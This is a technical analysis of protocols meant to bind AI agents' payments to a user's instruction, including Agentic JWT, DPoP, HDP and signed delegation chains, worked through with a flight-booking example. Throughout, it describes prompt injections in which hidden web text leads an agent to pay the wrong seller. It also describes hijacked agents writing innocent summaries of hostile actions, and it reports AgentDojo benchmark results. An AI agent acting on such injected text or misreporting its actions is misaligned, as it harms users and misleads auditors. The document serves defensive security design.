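The table has no row for the user because no field in the draft identifies one. The token's subject is the agent, and the delegation chain begins with the first agent. The draft's definition of an intent token includes "user approval status", but the field list has no field for it. To connect the token to a person, an investigator would need the authorization server's record of the credential sent with the request, and that credential may belong to the whole application.

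The token also doesn't include the user's instruction. If the user had asked for Toronto, or if the sub-agent had charged USD 1,400 instead of USD 847, the token would have been the same apart from its ID and times. The 2025 paper had a field, "execution_context", that could have carried some of these details. In Goswami's example, it holds the repository, the branch and the exact version of the code the agents are working on. For a flight, it could hold the destination, the date and the USD 1,500 limit, and the payment service could then refuse a charge above the limit. The June 2026 list doesn't include this field.

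Some software would make the link even less clear by reusing tokens. Keygent AI's *@keygent-ai/agentic-jwt-sdk*, a third-party library for Agentic JWT, stores each token under the agent, action and resource, but not the user, and reuses it for the same combination while it remains valid. If two customers booked flights through the same agent within five minutes, both payments could carry the same token.

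### Hashing the chain and the steps

For the two sequence fields, the server joins the names with vertical bars, computes the SHA-256 hash and keeps the first 16 hexadecimal characters. In the flight example, this gives:

delegation_chain = first 16 characters of SHA-256("orchestrator|flight-booker")

step_sequence_hash = first 16 characters of SHA-256("search|select|approve|pay")

A payment service that knows the expected names can compute both values and compare them with the token. If the application skipped the approval step, the second hash wouldn't match if the application reported this truthfully, but would match if it falsely reported the step as complete.

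The draft is inconsistent about what goes into the first hash. It describes the submitted chain as a list of parent agents, to which the server adds the requesting agent before hashing. Elsewhere, it describes the requesting agent as already last on that list. A server that followed both rules would include the name twice and get a different hash for the same chain.

The hashes hide very little because the agents' names are easy to guess. An operator with ten agents has 10 + 90 + 720 = 820 possible chains of up to three different agents, and anyone who knows the names can try them all instantly.

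Each hexadecimal character represents four bits, so the shortened hashes have 64 bits instead of 256. A forger would need around 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, or 18 billion billion, to find a second chain with the same hash as a given one. But someone who can choose both chains needs only around 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, or four billion, which is feasible on a single computer. The operator names its own agents, so it could in principle prepare two chains with the same hash and later present whichever suited it. There are easier ways to cheat, but keeping the full hash would rule this one out and add only 48 characters.

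The HMAC in the 2025 paper wouldn't help an outsider much, since a MAC can't prove to them which keyholder made it. The authorization server's signature on the token is better evidence, because it proves that the server asserted this chain. But neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agent signed the handover, so the signature doesn't prove that the orchestrator gave the sub-agent the job. *HDP* (2026), which describes a competing protocol, points out that JWT has no equivalent of a chain that several parties sign.

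### Testing the token against the five claims

The user has no key in this protocol, so the token can't establish the key claim. Once the user or an administrator authorises the application, the operator's software requests each token without the user signing anything.

The token makes it hard for whoever runs the authorization server to deny that the server authorised the sub-agent to call the payment service at a certain time. Its value as evidence depends on who that is. If a bank runs the server, the token is fairly independent evidence of what the operator's software requested. If the operator runs it, the token is only the operator's own statement, although the operator can't change it once the payment service has a copy.

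The token also provides no evidence of what the user saw or meant. Even if a person approved the payment, the token records only that the approval step was on the list, not whether the screen showed the price, the seller or a nineteen-hour stopover.

The token can't show that the orchestrator left "next Tuesday" out of its summary, because the agents, workflow and steps are the same whether the sub-agent received the full sentence or a damaged version.

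Agentic JWT does better against some hijackings. Suppose hidden text causes the search agent to request a payment. The server will refuse to issue the token if workflow checking is on, the workflow reserves the payment step for another agent, and the shim reports accurately. The refusal stops the attack and leaves a record. This is an improvement over one broad token that every agent in the application can use.

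But hidden text can also cause the right agent, at the right step, to pay the wrong seller. *AI Identity* calls this pattern a confused deputy. An intent token for the payment step would be valid in both an honest booking and a hijacked one, so it can't show what caused the payment. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025), the first version of the draft, excludes model unpredictability and language model safety from the protocol's scope.

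Whether the token helps show that a request fits the task depends on how well the registered workflow represents what the user wants. Goswami writes that approved workflows "are a representation of user intent". That is reasonable for patching software, where a company decides in advance that every patch must go through analysis, planning and approval. An agent that follows those steps is largely doing what the company wanted. The same could be true of refunds or payroll.

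It is much less true of the flight. An administrator wrote the steps before the user typed anything, and the same steps can lead to a good booking or a terrible one. More specific workflows would help, but someone has to register each one, which Goswami acknowledges makes the system harder to scale and govern. One suggested solution is to infer workflows automatically from the application's source code. This would save work but provide weaker evidence of intent, because the workflows would describe what the software does rather than what anyone asked for.

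### Trusting the shim

The checksum check compares a checksum from the registry with one from the client. A match is good evidence that the agent has its registered settings only if the shim computed the client's checksum from the running agent. A modified shim could send the registered checksum no matter what the agent was running. The checksum isn't secret, since every intent token contains it.

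Goswami tries to protect the shim by having it send a checksum of its own code, which the server compares with the official releases. A modified shim could send a copy of the official checksum instead. Goswami suggests a tamper-proof shim for high-security settings. Other credentials in the request stop an outsider who knows only the checksum, but in a dispute between a user and an operator, the operator normally controls the machine that runs the shim.

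A newer client, auth51, requires even more trust because it lets the application supply the checksum. The November 2026 release of this Python package describes it as the successor to the original shim. Its documentation lists recomputing the checksum locally and signing requests with the agent's key as future work. By default, if auth51 can't obtain a token, it sends the agent's request without one. This keeps agents running when the authorization server is down, but a service that accepts such requests loses the token's protection during the outage.

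### What the checksum leaves out

Even if the shim is honest, the checksum covers only the prompt template, not the text that the application inserts while the agent runs. A booking agent's template might read "Find a flight for this request: [request]. Here are the search results: [results]." The user's sentence goes into the first blank, and any hidden text on a web page goes into the second. Neither changes the checksum, because it must stay the same from one booking to the next to serve as an identity.

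Goswami acknowledges that legitimate substitutions are hard to tell from prompt injections. The proposed defence checks the fixed template and allows only listed kinds of substitution, but Goswami writes that it still needs testing in a range of real situations. A rule that allows search results in the second blank will also allow a search result that contains a hidden command.

Keygent AI nevertheless advertises that when a prompt injection tampers with an agent's prompt, the checksum fails and the server refuses the token. This is true if an attacker edits the registered template and the shim notices, but not in the more common case, where the attacker puts text on a page that the agent reads. *TessPay* (2026), a payment design that uses Agentic JWT, warns that sophisticated injections may bypass static checksums. It proposes research into monitoring agents as they run and revoking their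 permissions if they behave abnormally, and calls for broader peer review of the checksum and the delegation chain.

### The evidence so far

Goswami built a Python prototype in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software. A supervisor directs a planner, a classifier and a patcher, and the patcher has permission to change the code. Goswami reproduced the threats with ordinary OAuth tokens, then repeated the scenarios with intent tokens. Goswami reports that the new system stopped the threats by refusing to issue a token, denying access or enforcing some other rule. The tests used a proxy server in front of GitHub because GitHub doesn't support the protocol.

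This supports the claim that the parts work together and can block certain attacks. It is poor evidence on T10 because the prototype starts when someone changes the code in a repository, which leaves no user instruction to connect to the patch. A proper test of T10 would have to use many different instructions, some altered in transit and some competing with hidden text, and measure how often an outside examiner could match each action to the right instruction.

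The 2025 paper reports an overhead of less than a millisecond, and the June 2026 draft reports that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer than in standard OAuth. Either delay is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. The 2025 paper defers the full security and performance results to a journal article, which does not seem to have appeared. The June 2026 draft still refers readers to the 2025 paper for the experimental evaluation.

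The protocol isn't an internet standard. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream and no intended status as a finished IETF document, although Goswami labels it "Informational". Internet-Drafts last for at most six months and, under their standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The current version expires on 29 December 2026 unless Goswami replaces it. Goswami has a pending US patent application on the system and, in *Abhishek Goswami's Statement about IPR related to draft-goswami-agentic-jwt* (2026), offers a royalty-free licence to anyone who implements the specification.

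### Hashing the user's own words

A token would be tied more directly to an instruction if it included a hash of what the user typed. The user's app would compute SHA-256("book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday"), and the authorization server would put the result in the token and sign it. The payment service would then have a dated hash of the instruction without having to read it, and if the operator's copy were later edited, it would no longer match the hash.

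*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) puts the user's own instruction in a signed credential. A later IETF draft of the same proposal leaves out the words of the instruction, though the agent may include a hash of them.

A plain hash of a short sentence doesn't keep the sentence private, however. A payment service can guess the sentence and check each guess against the hash, even though SHA-256 can't be run backwards. With 5,000 destinations, seven weekdays and 100 ways of phrasing the request, there are 3.5 million candidates, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds. Two users who type the same sentence also produce the same hash, so an observer can tell that they asked for the same thing without guessing the sentence.

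The usual remedy is a salt, a random value *r* that the app generates afresh for each instruction *m*. The token then carries

*h* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that the app joins the two together. With a random salt of 128 bits, someone who guesses the right sentence still has 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts to try. If there is a dispute, the user or the operator shows the judge *r* and *m*, and the judge recomputes *h*.

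The salt has to stay out of the token, because anyone who could read it could go back to guessing sentences. Websites often store password salts next to the hashes, but those salts mainly stop an attacker from using one set of guesses against many accounts. The user and the operator should each keep a copy of the salt, since whoever held the only copy could claim to have lost it. The salt should also have a fixed length, so that nobody can move characters from the sentence into the salt and present a different instruction with the same hash.

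Shortening this hash to 64 bits, as the draft does for its chains, would be a serious mistake. A user could write one instruction for Tokyo and another for Toronto, each with 32 places where either of two wordings works. That gives about four billion versions of each, enough for a good chance that one of the Tokyo versions has the same hash as one of the Toronto versions. The user could send that Tokyo version, fly to Tokyo, and later produce the matching Toronto version as proof that the agent had booked the wrong city. With the full 256 bits, finding such a pair isn't feasible.

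A salted hash would fix the wording of the instruction, but software can copy the hash from token to token without passing on the instruction itself. The orchestrator could give the sub-agent a careless summary and still attach the correct hash to the payment request. To show that the original instruction arrived, the sub-agent's software would have to hash the text it received and compare the result with *h*, which requires the orchestrator to pass on both the original text and the salt. If the operator's server computes the hash, the user can still say that the server hashed a sentence nobody typed, and only a signature over the hash from the user's own device would rebut that.

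## What does a proof-of-possession key add?

An intent token doesn't show who presented it, even if it contains a salted hash of the user's sentence. Someone who copies the sub-agent's token from a log can use it until it expires, and the payment service can't distinguish the thief's request from the sub-agent's. The operator can therefore easily deny responsibility for any disputed charge by blaming a stolen token.

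A proof-of-possession key makes that denial much less plausible. The requester must sign each request with this private key, so a stolen token alone is useless.

### From token to signed request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an IETF standard, adds such a key to OAuth. For the flight, it would work like this:

1. The sub-agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key.
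2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a "proof", a small record that contains the public key and that the software has signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token with a hash of the public key in its "cnf" (confirmation) field, which an earlier standard, RFC 7800, defines.
4. To charge the card, the software sends the payment service the token and a new proof for this request.
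5. The payment service verifies the proof's signature with the public key in the proof, then checks that the hash of this key matches the one in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches the request.

A thief could sign a proof with a different key, but that key's hash wouldn't match the one in the token. Changing the hash in the token would break the authorization server's signature.

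Each proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. If the sub-agent uses one key for several customers, the token hash prevents someone who captured the proof for one customer's payment from using it with another customer's token.

DPoP requires digital signatures for these proofs and doesn't allow MACs, so a judge who sees a valid proof can rule out that the payment service forged it.

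### What the signature covers

A web request has a method, an address, some headers and usually a body. For the flight, the method is POST, which submits data, and the address is the payment service's page for charges. The token is in a header. The body contains the amount (USD 847), the airline's name as the payee, and a reference to the stored card.

A DPoP proof covers a web request's method and address, but not its body or anything after a question mark in the address. Fett and colleagues chose this limited coverage because software along the way can rewrite a request without changing its meaning, and a signature over the whole request is difficult to keep valid when that happens. They rely on TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, to protect the body in transit. Developers can add more fields to the proof, such as a hash of the body, but the standard doesn't require any.

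The same DPoP proof is therefore valid for a charge of either USD 847 or USD 1,400. If the payment service overcharges the user and edits its records to match, the proof will still verify.

In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), the client instead proves that it has the private key when it sets up the encrypted connection. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, a file that holds the matching public key. The payment service must reject the token if it arrives over a connection with any other certificate.

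TLS then protects everything on that connection from outsiders, including the amount. But the client's signature covers only the connection setup. After that, both sides protect the data with shared secret keys, so, as with a MAC, the payment service could itself have produced any message in its records. Certificate-bound tokens protect well against thieves, but they leave the payment service with little proof of what the sub-agent asked it to charge.

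TLS protection also ends where the connection ends, which may be a gateway at the edge of the payment service's network. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) addresses this by letting the sender sign chosen parts of the request itself. The signature also covers the list of chosen parts, so nobody can later shorten the list without invalidating the signature.

To include the body in the signature, the sub-agent's software hashes it, puts the hash in the Content-Digest header and signs that header. The payment service must verify the signature and check that the hash matches the body it received. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the old hash in place.

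The table compares a DPoP proof with an HTTP Message Signature when someone changes a request after the payment service has saved it. The signature covers the method, the full address, the token and the body's hash.

| Change to the saved request | Does the DPoP proof expose it? | Does the HTTP Message Signature expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The address for charges becomes the one for refunds | Yes | Yes |
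| Another customer's token replaces the original | Yes | Yes |
| Details after a question mark in the address change | No | Yes |
| USD 847 becomes USD 1,400 | No | Yes |
| A reseller replaces the airline as payee | No | Yes |
| A header that nobody signed changes | No | No |

The answers in the second column depend on the sender's choices. Backman and colleagues point out that a signature could cover no parts of the message, which would let an attacker attach it to any message. As in JWS, a "signature" can also be a MAC, so anyone relying on a signed request has to check the algorithm as well as what the signature covers.

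Neither kind of signature stops someone from sending the same request twice, so the payment service has to remember the identifiers it has already seen. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several servers handle the same address without shared records. They require servers to accept each proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, but that could still be long enough for a double charge.

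HTTP Message Signatures can also protect the user and the operator against the payment service. The service can sign its reply together with parts of the original request. If those parts include the hash of the request's body, the service can't later deny having received a request for USD 847. This works only if the sub-agent's software included the hash in its request and saves both the request and the reply.

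### What a valid signature proves

With a digital signature over the body, the payment service can prove that someone with access to the private key signed a request to charge the card USD 847 and pay the airline. The operator can no longer blame a thief who had only the token, or accuse the payment service of inventing the amount.

The signature doesn't show that any user asked for the flight. Like an intent token, it would still be valid if the orchestrator had left out "next Tuesday" or the payee had come from hidden text. It doesn't establish the key claim either, because the key belongs to the agent, not the user.

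Goswami acknowledges in the 2025 paper on Agentic JWT that DPoP reduces replay attacks but doesn't solve the split between intent and execution. The June 2026 draft lists proof-of-possession keys as a remedy for replayed tokens and manipulated delegation chains, but not for T10, the missing link between user intent and agent action.

### The "Bearer" label in Agentic JWT

Agentic JWT requires every intent token to carry the agent's full public key in a "cnf" field, but it also requires the authorization server to label each token "Bearer". The draft lists the check for possession of the key as optional for resource servers, and its security advice is only that they "SHOULD" make it. A payment service that skips the check will accept a stolen token.

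A token with this label can still be protected. Clients also send certificate-bound tokens in the bearer format, for example, and the payment service must then compare the certificates. The label matters more in DPoP, because a token that the authorization server returns with any type other than "DPoP" doesn't have DPoP's protection, and a client that considers this protection important must discard the response. Since Goswami recommends DPoP for checking possession, a client that followed both documents literally might discard every intent token it received.

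Ordinary DPoP tokens have a similar weakness with older software. A server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept one as a bearer token, because servers normally ignore token fields they don't recognise. Fett and colleagues note that this makes gradual upgrades easier. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must reject a DPoP token that arrives as a bearer token.

In a dispute, a saved token with a "cnf" field shows which key should have signed the request. It doesn't show that anyone signed the request or that the payment service checked the signature. The payment service also needs to keep the signature and the exact request.

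### Whose key is it?

A judge also needs to know whose key made the signature. In DPoP, the client chooses its own key and the proof doesn't authenticate the client, so some other record has to connect the key to the operator. In Agentic JWT, that record could be the authorization server's registry of agents.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for identifying bots and agents on the web, uses HTTP Message Signatures to let a website check which operator a request came from. An airline could use this to decide whether to let an agent search its fares. But an operator can use the same key for all its customers, so the airline couldn't tell from the signature which customer wanted a flight to Tokyo, or whether any did.

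Once the key's owner is known, the dispute is likely to be about who could have used the key, which depends largely on where it is kept.

In Goswami's 2025 design, the shim runs inside every agent process and derives a separate key for each agent, so that one agent can't use another's token. This helps when several agents share an application. But code that takes control of the process may be able to read or use the key. The operator could therefore blame a compromised software library or a dishonest employee for the payment. The user could claim that the operator itself signed the request, without any agent.

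**In a protected kernel.** In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the private key in a trusted component, the "kernel", which signs at the agent's request and gives the agent only the signature. A registry signs an identity card that links the matching public key to the agent's developer, code, operator and deployment. The card doesn't identify the user unless the user is also the operator.

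The kernel signs a record of each action, and Zou and colleagues argue that the agent can't deny taking a signed action without claiming that someone compromised the kernel. The credibility of that claim depends on how the kernel protects the key. They describe three options: file permissions for development and testing, the operating system's keychain for production, and a secure enclave (an isolated area of a processor) for high-stakes uses. With file permissions, an administrator of the machine can usually read the key, so the operator could blame an administrator and the user could blame the operator.

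A hijacked agent is a harder problem because it doesn't need to steal the key. Zou and colleagues assume that an attacker can control the agent's application logic, for example through prompt injection, but that the kernel never signs without authorisation. If the sub-agent is authorised to make payments, hidden text could lead it to request a signature for paying the wrong seller, and the kernel would sign. The design excludes this case as an "LLM-level cognitive failure rather than a protocol flaw". The design still stops the attacker from forging earlier records if the kernel is intact. InterSAGE is still only conceptual, with detailed proofs and performance tests left to later papers.

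A key that can't leave a secure chip or enclave is much harder to copy, even for the operator's own staff, so the operator has fewer people to blame. But Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who runs code in the client can still create new proofs while the client is online, even if the key can't be exported. The operator could claim that this happened. To answer that claim, the payment service would need evidence of what software was running and which programs could request signatures.

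If the key is on the user's phone and can't be copied, the operator can't sign a request without the phone, so the user can't easily accuse the operator's staff of inventing one. But if the booking app can use the key without asking, the user can still blame the app or malware. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature would make that claim less plausible, although the user could still dispute what the screen showed.

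The user might also misuse the key and then deny it. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer, dates them in the future and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A user could try to create future-dated proofs on a phone, use them from another device, and then point out that the phone was switched off when the payment went through. The payment service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value (a nonce) that the service has recently supplied. Without a nonce, a requester could use a proof signed earlier without having the key at the time of the request.

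A key on the phone is also inconvenient when the agent runs on the operator's servers. Either the phone has to be online to sign each request, or the user has to authorise a key that the agent can use without the phone.

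## Can signatures carry an instruction through several agents?

When the user's phone can't sign every request, agents have to pass along the user's authority without the phone. A delegation chain is the ordered record of these handovers, from the user to the agent that acts. Several protocols add signatures to this record so that a judge could trace a payment back to the user.

OAuth already has a way to state who acts for whom. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an IETF standard from 2020, lets an agent swap one token for another at the authorization server. The new token can have an "act" field, which names the agent that now acts for the user. After a second handover, the field names the new agent and contains the old field:

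`{"sub": "user-4821", "act": {"sub": "flight-booker", "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}}}`

This token identifies the user and lists the agents in readable form, whereas Agentic JWT keeps only a short hash of the agents' names. But only the authorization server signs this token, and under the standard, services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding on access. As *HDP* points out, every exchange also needs a reachable authorization server, and the standard doesn't tie the token to a particular human decision. The token would therefore look the same for a flight to Toronto, as an intent token would.

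### A signed chain for the flight

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) keeps the user's request and every handover in a single token. The latest version is an Internet-Draft from October, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026).

The token begins with a record *R* of what the user asked for. It contains an identifier for the user, the session, the times and the request in natural language, where practical in the user's own words. It also states how sensitive the data is and whether the agent may use the network or save anything, and it can list the tools and resources that the user allowed. There is no field for a price limit, so the USD 1,500 has to go into the text of the request. An "issuer", meaning a person or system that creates the token for the user, signs the record with a private key *k*:

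s<sub>0</sub> = Sign(k, R)

Each agent that handles the task then adds a hop. This contains the agent's name and role, the time, the number of the hop that triggered it, and a summary of how the agent read the task. The issuer signs each new hop together with the first signature and all the earlier hops:

s<sub>n</sub> = Sign(k, [s<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n−1</sub>, s<sub>n−1</sub>, h<sub>n</sub>])

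A chain for the flight might have these three hops:

| Hop | Agent | Triggered by | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Orchestrator | The user's request | Find and buy the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, up to USD 1,500; delegate to flight-booker |
| 2 | Flight-booker | Hop 1 | Lowest fare is USD 847; ask the payment tool to pay the airline |
| 3 | Payment tool | Hop 2 | Charge USD 847 to the stored card |

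An auditor can check the chain years later and without a network connection, using only the token and the issuer's public key:

1. Check that the token uses a known version of the protocol.
2. Remove the hops and verify s<sub>0</sub> over the original record.
3. Check that the hops run 1, 2, 3 without gaps, that each refers to the user or an earlier hop, and that the times never go backwards.
4. Verify s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>.
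5. Check that the chain is no longer than any maximum set at the start.

If someone changes the fare in hop 2 to USD 1,400, s<sub>2</sub> no longer verifies, and neither does s<sub>3</sub>, which also covers hop 2. *HDP* states that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds but describes no test of this.

As with an intent token, the chain's value as evidence depends on who issues it. If the operator issues it, all four signatures are the operator's, and the operator could build a second chain that starts with a different sentence. If the user's phone issues it, the first signature supports the key claim, but the phone has to be online to sign every hop.

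Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop signature doesn't show that the named agent agreed to the hop or even knew of it. A future version may let agents sign their own hops, with each delegator signing the next agent's public key into the chain. Issuer signing would remain the default, partly because OAuth 1.0 required every client to sign its requests and developers found this hard to get right. OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement.

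The October draft also dropped one of the protocol's original uses. The earlier paper recommended that agents check the chain, including the expiry time and session, before acting. A reviewer, Alan Karp, objected that this would add a second access control system and give attackers another target. Services now must not use the token to decide whether to act. An HDP token therefore can't stop a bad payment, and it grants no authority that could be revoked.

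### An operator who denies its agent's output

HDP records summaries rather than the messages agents exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF's SPICE working group, proposes logging signed hashes of the messages.

In one example, a prompt injection leads agent A to write a harmful instruction. An AI filter misses it, and agent B acts on it. Agent A's operator then says that A never wrote the instruction and that a filter further along must have inserted it. Without a record that ties A to its output, nobody can disprove this.

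Under the proposed scheme, every agent and filter has its own key and signs a log entry containing hashes of what it received and what it produced. Suppose the search agent in the flight example writes "buy only from this reseller". If the agent's valid signature covers the hash of that sentence, its operator can't blame the filter. If an honest filter had changed the text, its entry would show different input and output hashes. A dishonest filter could record a false input hash, but it wouldn't match the output hash that the search agent signed.

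The entries go into a registry, and the authorization server combines their hashes in pairs until one is left, called the Merkle root. For entries with hashes e<sub>0</sub> to e<sub>3</sub>,

root = H(H(e<sub>0</sub> ‖ e<sub>1</sub>) ‖ H(e<sub>2</sub> ‖ e<sub>3</sub>)).

The server puts the root in the signed token, so anyone who kept the token can detect a later change to any of those entries. Checking one of eight entries requires only three other hashes.

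This is better evidence for the delivery claim than HDP's summaries, but it has gaps. The server computes the root when it issues a token, so the root can't cover a payment command that the sub-agent writes afterwards. The registry also stores only hashes, which are useless unless somebody keeps the messages. If the search agent signed one output and the booking agent signed a different input, the mismatch shows that something went wrong but not which agent is lying.

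Krishnan and colleagues require each agent's input hash to equal the previous agent's output hash. But the booking agent also reads the operator's system prompt and web pages. If its input hash covers everything it read, the two hashes won't match. If the hash covers only the previous agent's message, the log won't record the page whose hidden text may have hijacked the booking.

### Limits that can only narrow

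Neither of these records restricts what an agent may do. Other tokens, such as the macaroon that Google researchers introduced in 2014, carry limits that each holder can tighten but not loosen. The issuer computes a tag t<sub>0</sub> = MAC(k, id), where k is a secret key and id identifies the token. The orchestrator can add a limit c<sub>1</sub>, such as "at most USD 1,500", compute t<sub>1</sub> = MAC(t<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>), and pass on t<sub>1</sub> but not t<sub>0</sub>. The sub-agent can add more limits in the same way, but it can't remove c<sub>1</sub> without t<sub>0</sub>.

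Macaroons are weak evidence for a judge because they rely on MACs. Biscuit tokens use digital signatures instead, but whoever adds a limit signs it with a one-time key, so the signature doesn't by itself identify who added it.

*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) applies the same idea to human instructions. The user signs the first token, and each agent signs the tokens that it derives for others. A derived token can't expire later than its parent, cover more resources or drop a prohibition, and it must allow fewer further handovers. The token also includes the user's sentence for information, but software enforces only the structured limits.

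In Haberkamp's example, a chief financial officer tells an assistant to optimise cash positions and move idle balances above USD 10 million into short-term treasuries. The agents make eleven transfers totalling USD 340 million. Haberkamp writes that IPP is designed to show, with cryptographic precision, whether a transfer was what the officer meant or only what the officer said. The draft's sample token, apparently for this same instruction, falls well short of that because it loses part of the instruction's meaning before any agent passes it on. Neither its text nor its limits mention short-term treasuries. It caps each transaction at USD 50 million but sets no cap on the total, although IPP has a field for one. The transfers average about USD 31 million, so all eleven could pass even if the money went into corporate bonds.

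*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) adds a gate that checks each action against the signed limits before it happens. A sub-agent's limits must be a strict subset of its parent's. Taken literally, this means the orchestrator couldn't hand over the whole flight task without first removing something from it. Williams reports that checks take two to three milliseconds, based on Williams's own research, which the AI model Grok reviewed.

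Narrowing protects the user's limits but not the user's goal. The user asked for the cheapest ticket, but any ticket under USD 1,500 satisfies the cap. A hijacked orchestrator could also narrow the list of permitted sellers to a single expensive reseller. The new token's permissions would be a proper subset of the old one's, and all the signatures would be valid, but the sub-agent could buy only from that reseller.

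### Checking HAID's benchmark claim

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes HAID, a framework that combines narrowing limits with proof that a real person stands behind each agent. It responds to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which NIST asks how agents should prove their authority and handle delegation. The foundation calls HAID a blueprint rather than a new method, but also says the approach has shown "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks".

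That result probably comes from the blog post *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, which has very similar wording. The post describes intent-based access control, one of the building blocks HAID lists. A separate language model reads only the user's message and address book and writes a list of permissions, such as sending email to one address. A database then checks every tool call against the list.

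The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, with 40 tasks and six injections for each. In strict mode, the system blocked all 240 attacks but completed only 33.3% of tasks without asking the user for more permissions. In permissive mode, it completed 65.8% of tasks, but three attacks succeeded, each through a broad permission such as sending email to anyone. By the post's estimate, strict mode would complete about 80% of tasks if users approved the extra requests.

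"Near-perfect" therefore fairly describes the blocking rate, but it leaves out the trade-off. The rate is also not evidence about delegation chains, because the post describes neither signed handovers nor proof of personhood. Buying a flight would be hard for this system because the user names no seller, so the software has to either let the agent pay any seller or ask the user about the one the agent finds.

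The table compares the proposals, with macaroons and Biscuit as the older alternatives.

| Proposal | Who signs | What is bound | Can limits only narrow? | How authority ends | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDP | The issuer, for every hop | The request in words, and agents' summaries | No, the declared scope is fixed | It grants none | Working software; speed figures without a described test |
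| IPP | The user, then each agent | Structured limits; words for information | Yes | Agents check an online registry, every five seconds by default | No reported tests |
| SPICE intent chain | Each agent and filter | Hashes of inputs and outputs | It sets none; a companion draft covers authority | Someone revokes the session | No reported tests |
| Williams intent token | The user, then each delegating agent | Structured limits | Yes, strictly | Expiry, after 512 seconds by default | The author's own research |
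| HAID | Each delegator, traceable to a pseudonymous person | Permissions tied to a declared purpose | Yes | Authority lasts only for the task | A benchmark of one building block |
| Macaroon | No one; chained MACs protect it | Structured limits | Yes | Expiry, or the issuer discards the key | Production use for ordinary access control |
| Biscuit | The issuer, then holders with one-time keys | Structured limits | Yes | Expiry, or a list of revoked tokens | Production use for ordinary access control |

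### Valid signatures on a changed task

If the orchestrator's summary in hop 1 had been "buy the cheapest flight to Tokyo", without the date, the issuer would still have signed it and the chain would have passed all five checks. Dalugoda compares this kind of drift to an intern who is sent for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Access control systems don't block it because no agent exceeds its authority. *Intent Security* (2026), a threat analysis for such systems, lists intent drift alongside tampering and forged requests.

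HDP addresses this by keeping the user's words next to each agent's summary of them. An auditor who sees "next Tuesday" in the request but not in hop 1 can tell where the date was lost. This is useful, but Dalugoda calls it incomplete because the record is only as accurate as the summaries. An orchestrator could write a perfect summary but send the sub-agent a careless message. Storing a hash of the actual message beside each summary, as in the SPICE draft, would let the auditor compare the two.

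A hijacked agent can also write an innocent summary of a hostile action, and *HDP* acknowledges that the protocol can't detect this. Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway in front of its tools, write the hop instead. A gateway can reliably record that the agent asked to pay a reseller, but it can't determine whether the user's sentence or a web page prompted the request, so the claim about cause remains unresolved.

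None of the four Internet-Drafts measures how often agents lose or change part of a task, so they provide no basis for saying how many handovers an instruction can go through intact.

### Hops that nobody recorded

The orchestrator could also hand its HDP token to the sub-agent without adding a hop, or delete hops 2 and 3 afterwards. Each signature covers only what came before it, so the shortened chain still verifies. Dalugoda suggests comparing the last agent in the chain with the agent that presented the token. This catches an outsider with an old copy, but not an orchestrator that deletes its sub-agents' hops and presents the token itself.

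To expose that, someone else needs a copy. The payment service could keep an authenticated receipt with a hash of the full token it received, and an auditor could compare this with the chain that the operator later produces. The receipt still wouldn't reveal a hop that no agent added to the chain. For those cases, Dalugoda holds whoever passed on the task responsible for everything done with it. This is a sensible rule for a contract, but it doesn't show what happened.

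Tokens that grant authority make omissions harder. In UCAN, for example, each delegator signs a certificate for the next agent, and the service sees every certificate a request relies on. An agent can't leave out the certificate that gives it permission to pay, although it can still lend its key to another agent. Dalugoda concedes that such certificates record authority better than HDP does, and proposes putting the user's request and the agents' summaries in the certificates' metadata.

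An agent that works for several customers can also add a hop to the wrong chain. If Alice and Carol both want a flight to Tokyo, the agent might record Carol's purchase in Alice's token. The purchase fits Alice's request and every signature is valid, so the record doesn't show the mistake. Alice can truthfully deny that the purchase was hers, but she needs evidence from outside the record to prove it.

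### The person at the start of the chain

All of these chains depend on how well the first record identifies the user. The OpenID Foundation (2026) finds that people commonly give agents their own passwords, API keys and session cookies. The agent's actions then look the same as the user's in the logs. In the flight example, an agent logged in as the user could itself ask the issuer to create the first record. The chain would correctly lead back to the user's account, but the user could still plausibly deny having given the instruction.

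NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy. It reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to a user.

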